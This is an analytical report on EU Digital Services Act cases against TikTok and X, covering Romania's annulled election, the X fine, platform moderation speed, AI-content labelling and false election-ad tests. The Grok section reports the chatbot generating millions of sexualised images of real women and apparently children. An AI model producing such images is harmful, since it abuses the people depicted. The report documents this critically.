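The European Commission, the EU's executive, has used the Digital Services Act against TikTok and X, as it did in its preliminary finding against Meta. Both platforms are foreign-owned in Europe. ByteDance still owns TikTok outside the United States, and Elon Musk's American companies own X. Europeans use both, as Taiwanese voters do, but in Europe one regulator examines them under the same rules.

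The American government has openly defended X with a court filing and visa restrictions. Suspicion of TikTok centres on Romania, where officials accused it of favouring a far-right presidential candidate and suspected Russia, rather than China, of involvement.

### How the Digital Services Act reaches foreign companies

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of the owner's nationality. TikTok has 135.9 million and X has 115.1 million, according to the European Commission's list of cases. Both companies run their European services through Irish subsidiaries, which the Commission can contact and fine. Taiwan had no equivalent entity to contact or fine in Xiaohongshu's case.

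Under Article 34, these platforms must regularly assess the risks that their services create, including risks from their recommender systems. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or elections. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

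A platform breaks these articles if it never studied how its recommender might spread fake videos of candidates before an election, even if no such video appeared. The articles do not specify which videos a platform must remove, so leaving a candidate's fake confession up for a week does not by itself break them.

The Commission also does not have to show why a platform failed. A company that ignored a Russian network to please a government and one that ignored it to save money would both breach Article 35. This makes the law much easier to apply than one that requires proof of foreign control. A breach is therefore weak evidence that a home state was involved.

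The Commission can request information, order a company to preserve documents, and demand access to data and algorithms. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and may then publish preliminary findings, which the company can contest. The case can end with binding commitments from the company or with a decision that it broke the law, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion.

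In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it finishes investigating. On 22 April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to do so over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and that August it made binding commitments that ended the case. The Commission's list includes no similar threat against TikTok or X over an election.

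The table shows the main cases against the two companies as they stood in early December 2026.

| Platform | Subject | Opened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Elections, particularly Romania's | 17 December 2024 | Open, no preliminary findings |
| TikTok | Addictive design, protection of minors, "rabbit holes" | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings in February, July and November 2026 |
| TikTok | Researchers' access to data | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings in October 2025 |
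| TikTok | Advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | Binding commitments accepted on 5 December 2025 |
| X | Checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | 18 December 2023 | Fined €120 million on 5 December 2025, under appeal |
| X | Recommender system | 18 December 2023, extended 26 January 2026 | Open |
| X | Grok | 26 January 2026 | Open |

On the day the Commission fined X, partly for its poor advertising archive, it accepted TikTok's promise to improve its own. This is weak evidence of bias against American companies, because TikTok had offered commitments, while X had been contesting the Commission's findings since July 2024. The Commission has also published five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and only one against X. In May 2026 the Chinese shopping platform Temu received a larger fine than X, €200 million, because its risk assessment used general information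 about online shopping instead of examining Temu itself, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist hostile to NATO who had praised Vladimir Putin, came first with about 23% of the vote, though most polls had put him in single figures. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his campaign had taken place on TikTok.

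On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified documents from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done little until then. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu.

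The documents also described a campaign in which an agency paid influencers to make videos about the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters then suggested Georgescu. To a viewer, it would have looked as if many people had thought of him independently.

Romanian officials accused TikTok of giving Georgescu preferential treatment. Election material in Romania must carry an identifying code, and the officials said TikTok had not marked his videos as political, so the videos escaped restrictions that applied to his rivals. TikTok denied treating him differently.

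The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Romania voted again in May 2025. The election authorities had barred Georgescu, and Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won.

The 25,000 accounts and the payments are good evidence that somebody was manipulating TikTok, but much weaker evidence of how many votes this changed. The number of accounts gives some idea of how much was posted and how the recommender might have responded to false engagement, but it does not show how many views came from the manipulation rather than from Romanians who liked Georgescu. He might have done well anyway, since many voters were angry with the established parties.

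The declassified evidence of Russian involvement was mostly circumstantial. Officials described Romania as a target of Russian hostility and noted that the influencer campaign resembled one that Russia had run in Ukraine, but they published no evidence of a payment or an order from Moscow. Later that December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the money behind the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government. If so, the campaign, one of the main pieces of evidence for a Russian operation, began as a mainstream party's advertising and ended up helping Georgescu. This would not explain the 25,000 accounts or the user who paid $381,000.

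### How much of it was AI-generated?

The Constitutional Court mentioned the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign among its reasons for annulling the vote. It did not estimate how much of the material was AI-generated.

The methods the intelligence services described do not need AI. Paid influencers filmed themselves, old accounts became active again, and commenters repeated a name. In his popular videos, Georgescu himself rode a horse or did judo. AI could have written some of the comments, and software probably ran some of the accounts, but neither is a deepfake of a candidate.

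Labels telling viewers that a video is AI-generated would therefore have done little in Romania, because the deception was mostly about who had paid for the videos and how many real people supported Georgescu. The case is important for understanding how foreign-owned platforms influence elections, but it is weak evidence about synthetic media.

### TikTok's account and the European inquiry

TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed specifically at Romanians during 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). It made the report under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, which is associated with the Digital Services Act (DSA).

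The six networks could have contained a few hundred accounts or many thousands, and any removal after 24 November came too late to affect that day's vote. The removals are mild evidence against the idea that TikTok was protecting covert operations in general. They are little help in judging whether it was slow to act against the ones that helped Georgescu.

The Commission acted quickly after the first round but could not undo voters' exposure to content they had already seen. It requested information from TikTok on 29 November. On 5 December it ordered the company to preserve data about risks to elections, covering national votes in the EU until 31 March 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. It opened formal proceedings against the company on 17 December.

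Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 8 October 2026 that the inquiry was continuing, DailyBusiness.ro reports. Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents about disinformation on TikTok and its alleged amplification by bots, and the Commission had to analyse these before opening a case. Regnier said the aim was to ensure that election results reflected only the voters' choice, not to decide who should win. The Commission might also use evidence from other European elections.

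Nearly two years without preliminary findings is normal under the DSA. The European Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings on scam advertisements 31 months later. The November 2026 findings on TikTok's recommender came almost 33 months after the Commission opened that case.

Those findings concern "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed shows more and more of whatever a user responds to. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes concerns about videos on sadness, isolation and body image, and does not mention elections. But a feed that works this way would presumably also show angry voters more videos from an angry candidate. If TikTok had to change how strongly its recommender reacts to a user's behaviour, the change could affect political videos too. TikTok had called the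 earlier findings on its addictive design "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

### Would a Chinese-owned platform help a Russian operation?

If Russia was behind the campaign, TikTok's Chinese ownership does not easily explain the campaign's success. China might still have welcomed a Georgescu victory, because he opposed military aid to Ukraine and Beijing would probably not mind a NATO member turning against the alliance.

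But ordering TikTok to help him would have been reckless. ByteDance was fighting the American divestiture law and arguing in court that Beijing did not control what people saw on TikTok. If it lost the American market, Europe would be one of its largest remaining markets. A scheme in Romania would have risked both the court case and the European market to help one presidential candidate, although Romania's president does have real powers over foreign policy and defence.

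Weak enforcement is a simpler explanation and accounts for more of what happened. The operators used methods that work on any platform with a recommender, which tends to treat a sudden burst of likes and comments as a sign of interest in a video. They also paid influencers directly, which bypassed TikTok's advertising review. TikTok bans paid political advertisements but cannot reliably detect payments made elsewhere.

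The allegation of preferential treatment is the best evidence for the other side, because it concerns a decision about one candidate. TikTok might have failed to mark Georgescu's videos because somebody wanted him to win, because its staff thought he was a minor candidate, or because his team did not supply the code. The Commission could use TikTok's internal records to help settle this. If they showed that an employee had manually promoted Georgescu's videos, weak enforcement would no longer be a sufficient explanation, but it would still be unclear whether the employee had acted on instructions from Beijing, for money or out of enthusiasm.

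### Test accounts on TikTok and X

The campaign group Global Witness has tried to find out what the platforms recommend during European elections. Before Romania's repeat election in May 2025, it set up new TikTok accounts with politically balanced interests. Their feeds showed far more far-right content than other political content. TikTok disputed the method. By the time of the repeat vote, Georgescu's former supporters were backing another nationalist, George Simion, so the skew continued after Georgescu was no longer a candidate.

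Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, Global Witness ran a similar test that included X. It created three accounts on each platform, had them follow the main parties and their leaders equally, and recorded the political posts they were shown from accounts they did not follow. On TikTok, 78% of the posts that supported a party favoured the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which was polling at about 20%. On X, the figure was 64%.

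With three accounts per platform, the difference between 78% and 64% could easily be luck. It matters more that both platforms leaned heavily towards the AfD. Musk had endorsed the party and interviewed its leader on X in January, so he had a clear motive to promote it, but China had no such obvious favourite. Since the skew appeared on both platforms, the AfD's enthusiastic supporters and large output of short videos probably explain much of it better than ownership does.

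This does not clear X. A recommender can favour a party because the party's supporters are active or because the owner has adjusted it, and test accounts cannot tell the two apart. Records of changes to the recommender would be better evidence than more test accounts. On 17 January 2025, about five weeks before the German vote, the Commission ordered X to preserve documents and asked for access to some of its technical interfaces.

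Global Witness classified the posts by the party they supported, not by whether they were AI-generated, so its percentages do not measure the spread of political deepfakes. X also has fewer written rules to enforce than its rivals. For example, TikTok requires posters to disclose their use of AI, while X does not.

### The fine on X

The €120 million fine of December 2025 was the first under the DSA, and none of the Commission's three grounds for it involved failing to remove a post.

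Regulators called X's blue checkmark a deceptive design that could expose users to scams and manipulation, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Twitter used to give the checkmark to accounts whose identity it had checked, but under Musk anyone could buy one. A fraudster using a deepfake of a banker could look verified for a few euros a month.

X's advertising archive was also inadequate. Some of its information was wrong, which kept researchers from examining the risks of advertising on X, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Japanese officials used a similar archive to search for fake celebrity endorsements on Meta's platforms.

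The last ground was that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data, such as how many people had seen a post. Anyone measuring exposure to political deepfakes on X would need this data, so the company's failure to share it makes its record harder to judge.

X promised to fix the archive and speed up researchers' applications in an action plan that the Commission accepted on 15 July 2026. It will also stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes, and an outside auditor will then check the results. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had called the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted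 the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

The fine remains in dispute. Musk, X and its parent company, xAI Holdings, filed three appeals with the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*.

The Commission's €120 million fine on X comes to about €1 for each of X's monthly users in the EU, compared with about €2.70 per user for Temu. This makes it hard to argue that the Commission singled out an American company for the heaviest punishment, though it does not show that the Commission was lenient to X, because the two companies broke different rules.

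### Grok and the images it made on X

Grok is an AI chatbot built into X and made by Musk's company xAI. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images within days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to LexisNexis (2026).

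The totals are estimates from a sample, so they could be considerably too high or too low. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of them child sexual abuse material. Some might not meet the legal definition, but the problem would be very serious even if the real number were a tenth as large.

Grok posted its pictures on X in reply to users, so X avoided most of the difficulties that platforms have with synthetic media. It knew the pictures were AI-generated and could have blocked or labelled every one, whereas TikTok has to guess whether an uploaded video came from someone else's AI tool. X restricted the feature in January after an international outcry, first limiting it to paying users and then blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It is hard to see why X could not have introduced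 these restrictions earlier.

The European Commission opened an investigation into X's addition of Grok on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment beforehand. The Commission also extended its older inquiry into X's recommender, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Grok inquiry was still open in early December.

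X had published three annual risk reports by then, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. She concludes from Grok's legal and technical links to X that it is either part of the platform or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case, though X might argue that it is a separate product. Her conclusion seems right for the version that replies to posts on X, but it is less obvious for someone who uses Grok in its own app and never visits X.

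One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when tens of millions of people used the chatbot. This shortage of moderation capacity was voluntary, and she blames it on the pursuit of speed, edginess and market value.

A private owner's choices explain these images much better than state command, which is implausible because nobody has suggested that the American government wanted them. X's ownership by one man matters here because few people inside the company could overrule him, and it would matter in the same way whatever his nationality.

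The Commission's announcement of its Grok investigation did not list elections among the risks it was examining, and the images that caused the scandal were sexual, not political. A separate EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, but it will not affect tools that make convincing fake political videos, such as one of a minister resigning.

### American resistance to the European rules

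The United States has reacted to European enforcement much as a home state protecting its companies would. According to Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026), the State Department announced in 2025 that it would deny visas to people who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or research on misinformation. Techdirt notes that this would include people who try to keep child sexual abuse material off the internet.

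In late December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department restricted visas for Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex" (Kaye, 2026, *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*). One of the campaigners was Imran Ahmed, head of the CCDH, which published its estimate of Grok's images a month later. A US court ruled against the visa policy in July 2026.

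Crofts (2026) reported on 27 August, in *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*, that the US government had asked the General Court for permission to support X's appeal against the fine, and that the judges would first have to decide whether to admit the government to the case. The Justice Department announced its application on 24 September.

The US Department of Justice makes two main arguments in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). It says the European Commission is regulating American companies outside EU territory. It also objects that the Commission held Musk personally liable along with the companies, although the law normally separates shareholders from the companies they own.

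The territorial argument is weak for X itself, which serves 115 million people in the EU through a company in Dublin. The objection about Musk is more serious. European competition law has long treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one economic unit, but treating an individual and his unrelated businesses the same way goes further.

Far more than €120 million could depend on the outcome, because the limit on a fine rises with turnover and is much higher if the Commission can count all of Musk's companies together. For example, if X had a turnover of €3 billion and the combined companies had €30 billion (both figures are invented), the maximum fine would be €180 million for X alone and €1.8 billion for all the companies together. A company that can expect only a small fine has less reason to remove deepfakes quickly, so an American victory on this point could increase exposure to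 them.

### The free-speech argument and the European reply

American critics say Europe is making American companies suppress opinions that are legal in the United States. Rubio accused European ideologues of coercing platforms to punish American viewpoints. ADF International, which supports X's appeal, calls the DSA a censorship law in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026).

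This is not an accurate description of the X fine, because X could comply without deleting any posts, by changing the checkmark, repairing its archive and giving researchers access. Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, says the DSA does not discriminate between viewpoints. According to Cook and Chan, Regnier replied to the Justice Department that Europe has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

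The argument has more force against the cases still open. "Harm to civic discourse" is vague, and a platform that fears losing 6% of its turnover might remove lawful political posts to be safe. The DSA tries to prevent this by listing damage to freedom of expression among the risks that platforms must assess, and by letting users appeal against removals. Whether this is enough depends on the Commission's first decision in a case about political content, which it has not yet made.

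Romania is the critics' best example. Vice President JD Vance told European leaders in February 2025 that a democracy was not very strong if some foreign digital advertising could destroy it. The Romanian court cancelled an election, a much more drastic response to manipulation than labelling videos or fining a platform, on evidence that looked less conclusive a few weeks later. But it acted under Romanian law, before the Commission had opened its case against TikTok.

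The American position is also hard to reconcile with the law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States. Congress treated the risk of foreign manipulation as a reason to change a platform's owner, while the European Commission has asked the owners of TikTok and X for risk assessments and data. American officials could answer that the Supreme Court upheld the law as a way to protect personal data, not to control speech, and that China is an adversary while Europe is an ally.

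US pressure has not stopped the Commission so far. It opened the Grok inquiry about a month after the visa restrictions on Breton, and it has continued to defend the fine. The pressure may still have made officials more cautious. The inquiry into X's recommender has been open for almost three years, and the Commission accepted X's action plan despite the national regulators' doubts. But the Romanian case against TikTok has not produced any findings either, even though Washington spent years trying to separate TikTok from its owner. The delays in both cases may reflect the difficulty of proving how a recommender affected an election.

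## Comparing moderation across platforms and countries

The cases in Taiwan, Europe and the United States each concern a limited set of videos, advertisements or accounts that happened to attract attention. If a platform's home state affects moderation more generally, comparisons of many platforms in many countries should show the effect. For example, TikTok might remove fakes more slowly than American-owned platforms, or label fewer of them.

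Comparisons by academics, journalists and campaigners have had mixed results. In one study, TikTok removed illegal content faster than four American-owned platforms. But it came fourth out of five in a test of AI labels, and approved more false election advertisements than its American rivals in tests in the United States and Ireland.

### What the companies publish

TikTok publishes enforcement figures every quarter. From April to June 2026, it removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos posted, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, and 92.7% of the removed videos came down within 24 hours of posting. The other 7.3% was nearly 14 million videos, and TikTok does not publish how many people watched them. Even removal within 24 hours can be late, since the Facebook posts in Northeastern University's study drew half their engagement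 in a median of three hours.

TikTok has also published the share of removed videos that nobody had watched. In Kenya it was 92.9% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Pulse Kenya's *TikTok removes over 500,000 videos in Kenya for guideline violations* (2025). This is more useful than the 24-hour figure, but like TikTok's global figure for 2024, it covers only the videos that TikTok removed.

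TikTok's figures on AI-generated content are hard to compare between quarters. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* puts edited and AI-generated media at 34.4% of the videos TikTok removed, while Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 1.8% for the following quarter. A real drop of that size in three months is implausible, so one of the two figures probably has a different base. The lower one looks more plausible, because TikTok removed nearly 11,000 videos under the same policy in Kenya in the second quarter of 2026, about 1.5% of its removals there.

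| Company | Published figure closest to exposure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Share of removed videos that nobody had watched | Views of the rest, and videos that TikTok missed |
| Google (YouTube) | Share of all views that go to rule-breaking videos | How many of those videos used AI |
| Meta | Share of scam advertisements it removed before anyone reported them | Views before removal |
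| X | Posting and removal dates in the EU database | Dates that researchers trust |

YouTube comes closest to measuring exposure. In addition to its Violative View Rate, it groups removed videos by how many views they had received before removal, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. X publishes the reports the DSA requires, most recently in August 2026, but Truong and colleagues excluded it from their study of removal times because its entries in the EU database showed suspicious patterns.

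Companies usually report influence operations as numbers of networks or accounts, as TikTok did with the six networks it removed in Romania. In *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report*, Greer (2025) writes for the company that readers can follow trends across its reports, which cover 30 European countries, because its method has stayed the same. But readers have to trust the numbers, because TikTok did not sign up to a measure in the EU's disinformation code that would give independent auditors access to check some of its reporting.

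Counts of government requests are even less useful for detecting covert influence. Meta's restrictions under local law at least show which governments make open requests. But TikTok's count of formal requests would not include an instruction from Beijing to ByteDance's engineers, so a table with no Chinese requests would not rule out covert influence.

Since early 2026 the companies have had to use a common template for their EU reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) cites scams and fraud as an area where anyone can now easily compare how many moderation decisions different platforms make. Volume is an ambiguous measure, because a platform that removes a million scams may be unusually careful or may have a lot of scams.

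TikTok's American venture now publishes separate figures. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the venture removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and blocked the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts. Neither figure shows whether the new owners treat deepfakes differently.

### How long illegal content stays up

Truong and colleagues measured the time from posting to removal for 2024 entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, using only those in which the platform gave illegality as its reason. They then fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays. Under this curve, an item's chance of being removed at any moment is the same however long it has been up. The curve's mean, τ (tau), is the platform's average takedown delay.

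The last column of the table estimates f, the share of an item's views that occur before removal. The estimate is calculated from their delays and assumes that the average view arrives two days after posting.

| Platform | Removed items | Mean delay, τ | Views before removal, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 75% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 94% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 98% |
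| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 99% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 99% |

If removal times are exponential, the probability that an item is still up t days after posting is e^(−t/τ). Suppose that views also tail off exponentially and that v is the average lag between posting and a view. The density of views at time t is then (1/v)e^(−t/v), and each of those views happens only if the item is still up. Adding them all up gives:

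f = ∫₀^∞ (1/v) e^(−t/v) e^(−t/τ) dt = (1/v) / (1/v + 1/τ) = τ / (τ + v)

f is the probability that a given view comes before the removal. On TikTok, τ is 6 days and v is 2, so f is 6/8, or 75%.

On these figures, TikTok is nearly 50 times faster than YouTube but prevents only a quarter of the views, because the share prevented depends on how the delay compares with how quickly people watch. To prevent half the views, a platform's average delay must be as short as the average viewing lag, which here is two days. To prevent 90%, the delay must be about five hours. Cutting it from 286 days to 31 would prevent only another 5% of the views, whereas cutting it from two days to five hours would prevent another 40%.

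The results depend on the two-day lag, which is an assumption. If views arrived as fast as engagement did in the Facebook study, v would be about four hours and f on TikTok would be 97%. For a YouTube video that people keep finding through search, the average lag might be 200 days, and f would then be 59%. The shorter lags are more realistic for a deepfake in the last week of an election campaign.

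Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that a two-day lag is roughly right for an ordinary post. In them, moderation with an average delay of one day cut views of illegal content by about 60%, and the formula with that lag gives 67%.

A more serious weakness is that the data cover only items the platforms removed and reported. A platform that quickly removed the obvious cases and ignored the rest would have a short average delay, while one that searched its archive for old violations would have a long one. YouTube's average delay for privacy violations was 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, which looks more like a clean-up of old videos than a slow response to new ones.

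The sample also covers a small and unusual part of moderation. Platforms attribute less than 1% of their decisions to illegality and the rest to their own rules. About 92% of the YouTube items were copyright violations, while the TikTok items included none. Hate speech was the only category where both platforms faced similar content and the curves were close, with an average delay of 10 days on TikTok and 12 on YouTube. TikTok was much faster on child endangerment (1 day versus 88) and defamation (5 days versus 36).

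TikTok's average delay was 54 days for fraud, compared with 6 days for all its illegal content, which puts f at 96%. There is no comparable figure for fraud on YouTube. TikTok's 47-day delay for national security violations is hard to link to Beijing's influence, because the category covers whatever European law prohibits and the database does not give researchers the videos.

TikTok's six-day average and its claim to remove 92.7% of violations within a day can both be true, because the quarterly 92.7% figure covers everything TikTok removes worldwide, most of which its automated systems catch soon after upload. Content that a platform records as illegal in Europe is more likely to involve a complaint and a legal judgment.

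Most of the delay in moderation probably comes before anyone complains. Truong and colleagues note that platforms told European regulators their median response after a notice was under 24 hours. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, TikTok said in a report on hate speech that it reviewed 88.7% of flagged content within 24 hours. Legal deadlines that start with a notice therefore can do little to reduce exposure. Germany's former 24-hour rule for obviously illegal posts had this limit, as does Taiwan's two-day rule for deepfakes of candidates.

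### Which platforms label AI-generated uploads

A platform can label a synthetic video without judging whether its content is true, so labels are a simpler test of how platforms treat synthetic media. In October 2025, reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that the file carried a record of its AI origin, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

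One video is a tiny sample, but Indicator, the publication that counted nudify advertisements on Meta's platforms, ran a larger test that month with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool but no others. Google and Meta often failed to label even the output of their own tools, so platforms favouring their own tools explains little about which posts were labelled.

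Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that every platform except Instagram had improved. The right-hand column comes from *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), an analysis of the results by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

| Platform | Owner | Share labelled | Marks it missed |
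|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Microsoft, US | 67% | Meta's |
| Pinterest | Pinterest, US | 67% | Google's |
| YouTube | Google, US | About 50% | Meta's, among others |
| TikTok | ByteDance, China | About 33% | Meta's, among others |
| Instagram | Meta, US | 14% (15 of 105 images) | OpenAI's and Google's |

OpenAI and Google mark their files with different versions of C2PA, also called Content Credentials, a tamper-evident record of how a file was made. Meta uses a simpler tag in the image's ordinary metadata. Instagram seems to read only the simpler tag, and LinkedIn only C2PA. LinkedIn labeled exactly two-thirds of Indicator's uploads, which is the share it would label if the uploads came equally from the three companies and it read every mark from OpenAI and Google and none from Meta.

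TikTok did poorly, but an American-owned platform did much worse, and the technical explanation accounts for most of the pattern. Both Indicator's test and the upload test of summer 2026 were easier than catching a forger, who can choose a tool that adds no mark.

### Douyin and TikTok under different laws

ByteDance runs similar video apps inside and outside China, so comparing Douyin with TikTok holds the owner constant while the law changes.

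China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that make AI tools must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A platform such as Douyin must then check what people upload:

- If the metadata marks the file as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so.
- If there is no such mark but the uploader declares that AI was used, the platform must label the item as possibly AI-generated.
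- If there is neither, but the platform finds signs of AI, it must label the item as suspected AI-generated.

The rules also forbid people to delete or forge the labels.

China requires platforms to look for unmarked AI content. TikTok does some of this abroad, but mostly by choice. Even in Europe, the AI Act's labelling duties fall on makers of AI tools and publishers of deepfakes, not on platforms.

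The same company therefore has stricter duties where the law is stricter, as the legal explanation predicts. But the comparison has a large gap, because nobody appears to have run Indicator's test on Douyin to measure how many synthetic videos it actually labels. Similar laws in India, South Korea, Vietnam and California will allow the same comparison for Instagram and YouTube.

Someone who believes Beijing directs TikTok could read the contrast differently. The Chinese rules help Beijing control information at home, because the hidden label identifies the service that produced the file, and Beijing may not mind if fakes circulate freely abroad. But Instagram, which Beijing does not own, labelled even less than TikTok did, and this weakens that reading.

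Deepfakes of Taiwanese politicians would be a better test. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found many on Douyin from late 2024, before the rules existed. If Douyin now labels most synthetic videos but not fakes of President Lai, the difference would be hard to explain without politics.

TikTok added several tools abroad in 2026. Southern (2026) reports in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* that the company said in July it would test a way to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine. Targeting accounts makes sense because an operation that posts hundreds of videos is easier to recognise than any single video. TikTok also joined the steering committee of the coalition behind C2PA, which may help it read the marks it missed in Indicator's test.

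In November TikTok launched a tool that lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). This should shorten the time it takes to notice a deepfake, which seems to cause most of the delay. But the person in the video still has to report it, and by then many people may have watched it. The tool also doesn't help private people whose faces romance scammers have copied, and it doesn't work against invented presenters who resemble no real person, like the AI-generated women in the videos about Singapore.

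### Trial advertisements with election falsehoods

Global Witness, which ran the test accounts in Romania and Germany, has also tested how platforms review advertising. It submits advertisements with blatantly false claims about elections, such as one in Ireland that told people to vote by text message, and withdraws them after the review but before they can run. The table also includes a similar test by Amnesty International in 2026.

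| Election | Share of false advertisements approved |
|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | Facebook 100%, YouTube 100% |
| United States, 2022 | TikTok 90%, Facebook 20% in English and 50% in Spanish, YouTube 0% |
| India, 2024 | YouTube 100% |
| Ireland, May 2024 | TikTok 16 of 16, YouTube 2 of 16, X 0 of 16 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | TikTok 0%, YouTube 0% |
| United States, October 2024 | TikTok 4 of 8, Facebook 1 of 8 |
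| Brazil, August 2026 | Facebook 8 of 14 |

TikTok did poorly in the 2022 American tests, even though its ban on all political advertising made its decision easier than its rivals'. This may not mean that a Chinese-owned company was careless about American elections, since American-owned YouTube also failed to catch false advertisements in Brazil. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S* reports that YouTube approved every one there, at about the same time as it rejected every one in the United States and banned the testers' channel. The falsehoods were very similar, so YouTube evidently had the means to catch them in both countries but used them only in the United States.

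Global Witness (2024) found that TikTok approved all 16 advertisements in Ireland, then stopped every one in the United Kingdom a few weeks later. TikTok had the same owner both times, and the advertisements were in English in both countries.

TikTok said that its systems had flagged all 16 Irish advertisements and that one moderator had then approved them by mistake. If so, the approvals are more like one mistake than 16 separate ones, and the gap between TikTok and X in that test is less informative than it seems. TikTok said it had retrained the moderator and changed how it reviews advertisements that may be political. Either those changes or the smaller size of the British test could explain the British result.

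Global Witness also let one harmless advertisement run, although its text, "It's an election year!", broke TikTok's ban on political advertising. It received more than 12,000 views in less than an hour. TikTok had said that it may review advertisements again after they go live, but any such review came too late to prevent those views.

After Global Witness's American test in October 2024, TikTok's spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the company had approved the four advertisements at the first stage of moderation and that they did not run. This is a weak defence, because Global Witness designs its tests so that false advertisements never run.

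In Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), Facebook approved eight of 14 false advertisements and held the other six for an identity check. It also held a neutral advertisement about the election, which suggests that the system was detecting political content rather than false claims. Advertisements that attacked politicians or courts usually triggered the check, but three of the four that called for the military to take power were approved. One of them told people not to vote.

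An identity check is still an obstacle for an anonymous foreigner, although someone who rents an established advertising account, as Reuters did, might avoid it. Amnesty submitted its advertisements from London, using an unverified account and without declaring them as political, although Brazilian law requires that declaration. Amnesty wrote to Meta before publishing and received no reply.

None of these tests concerned AI in particular. The Irish advertisements, for instance, were lines of black text on a coloured background. A company that approves a plain instruction to vote by text message seems unlikely to be better at catching a realistic fake video, but the tests do not show this.

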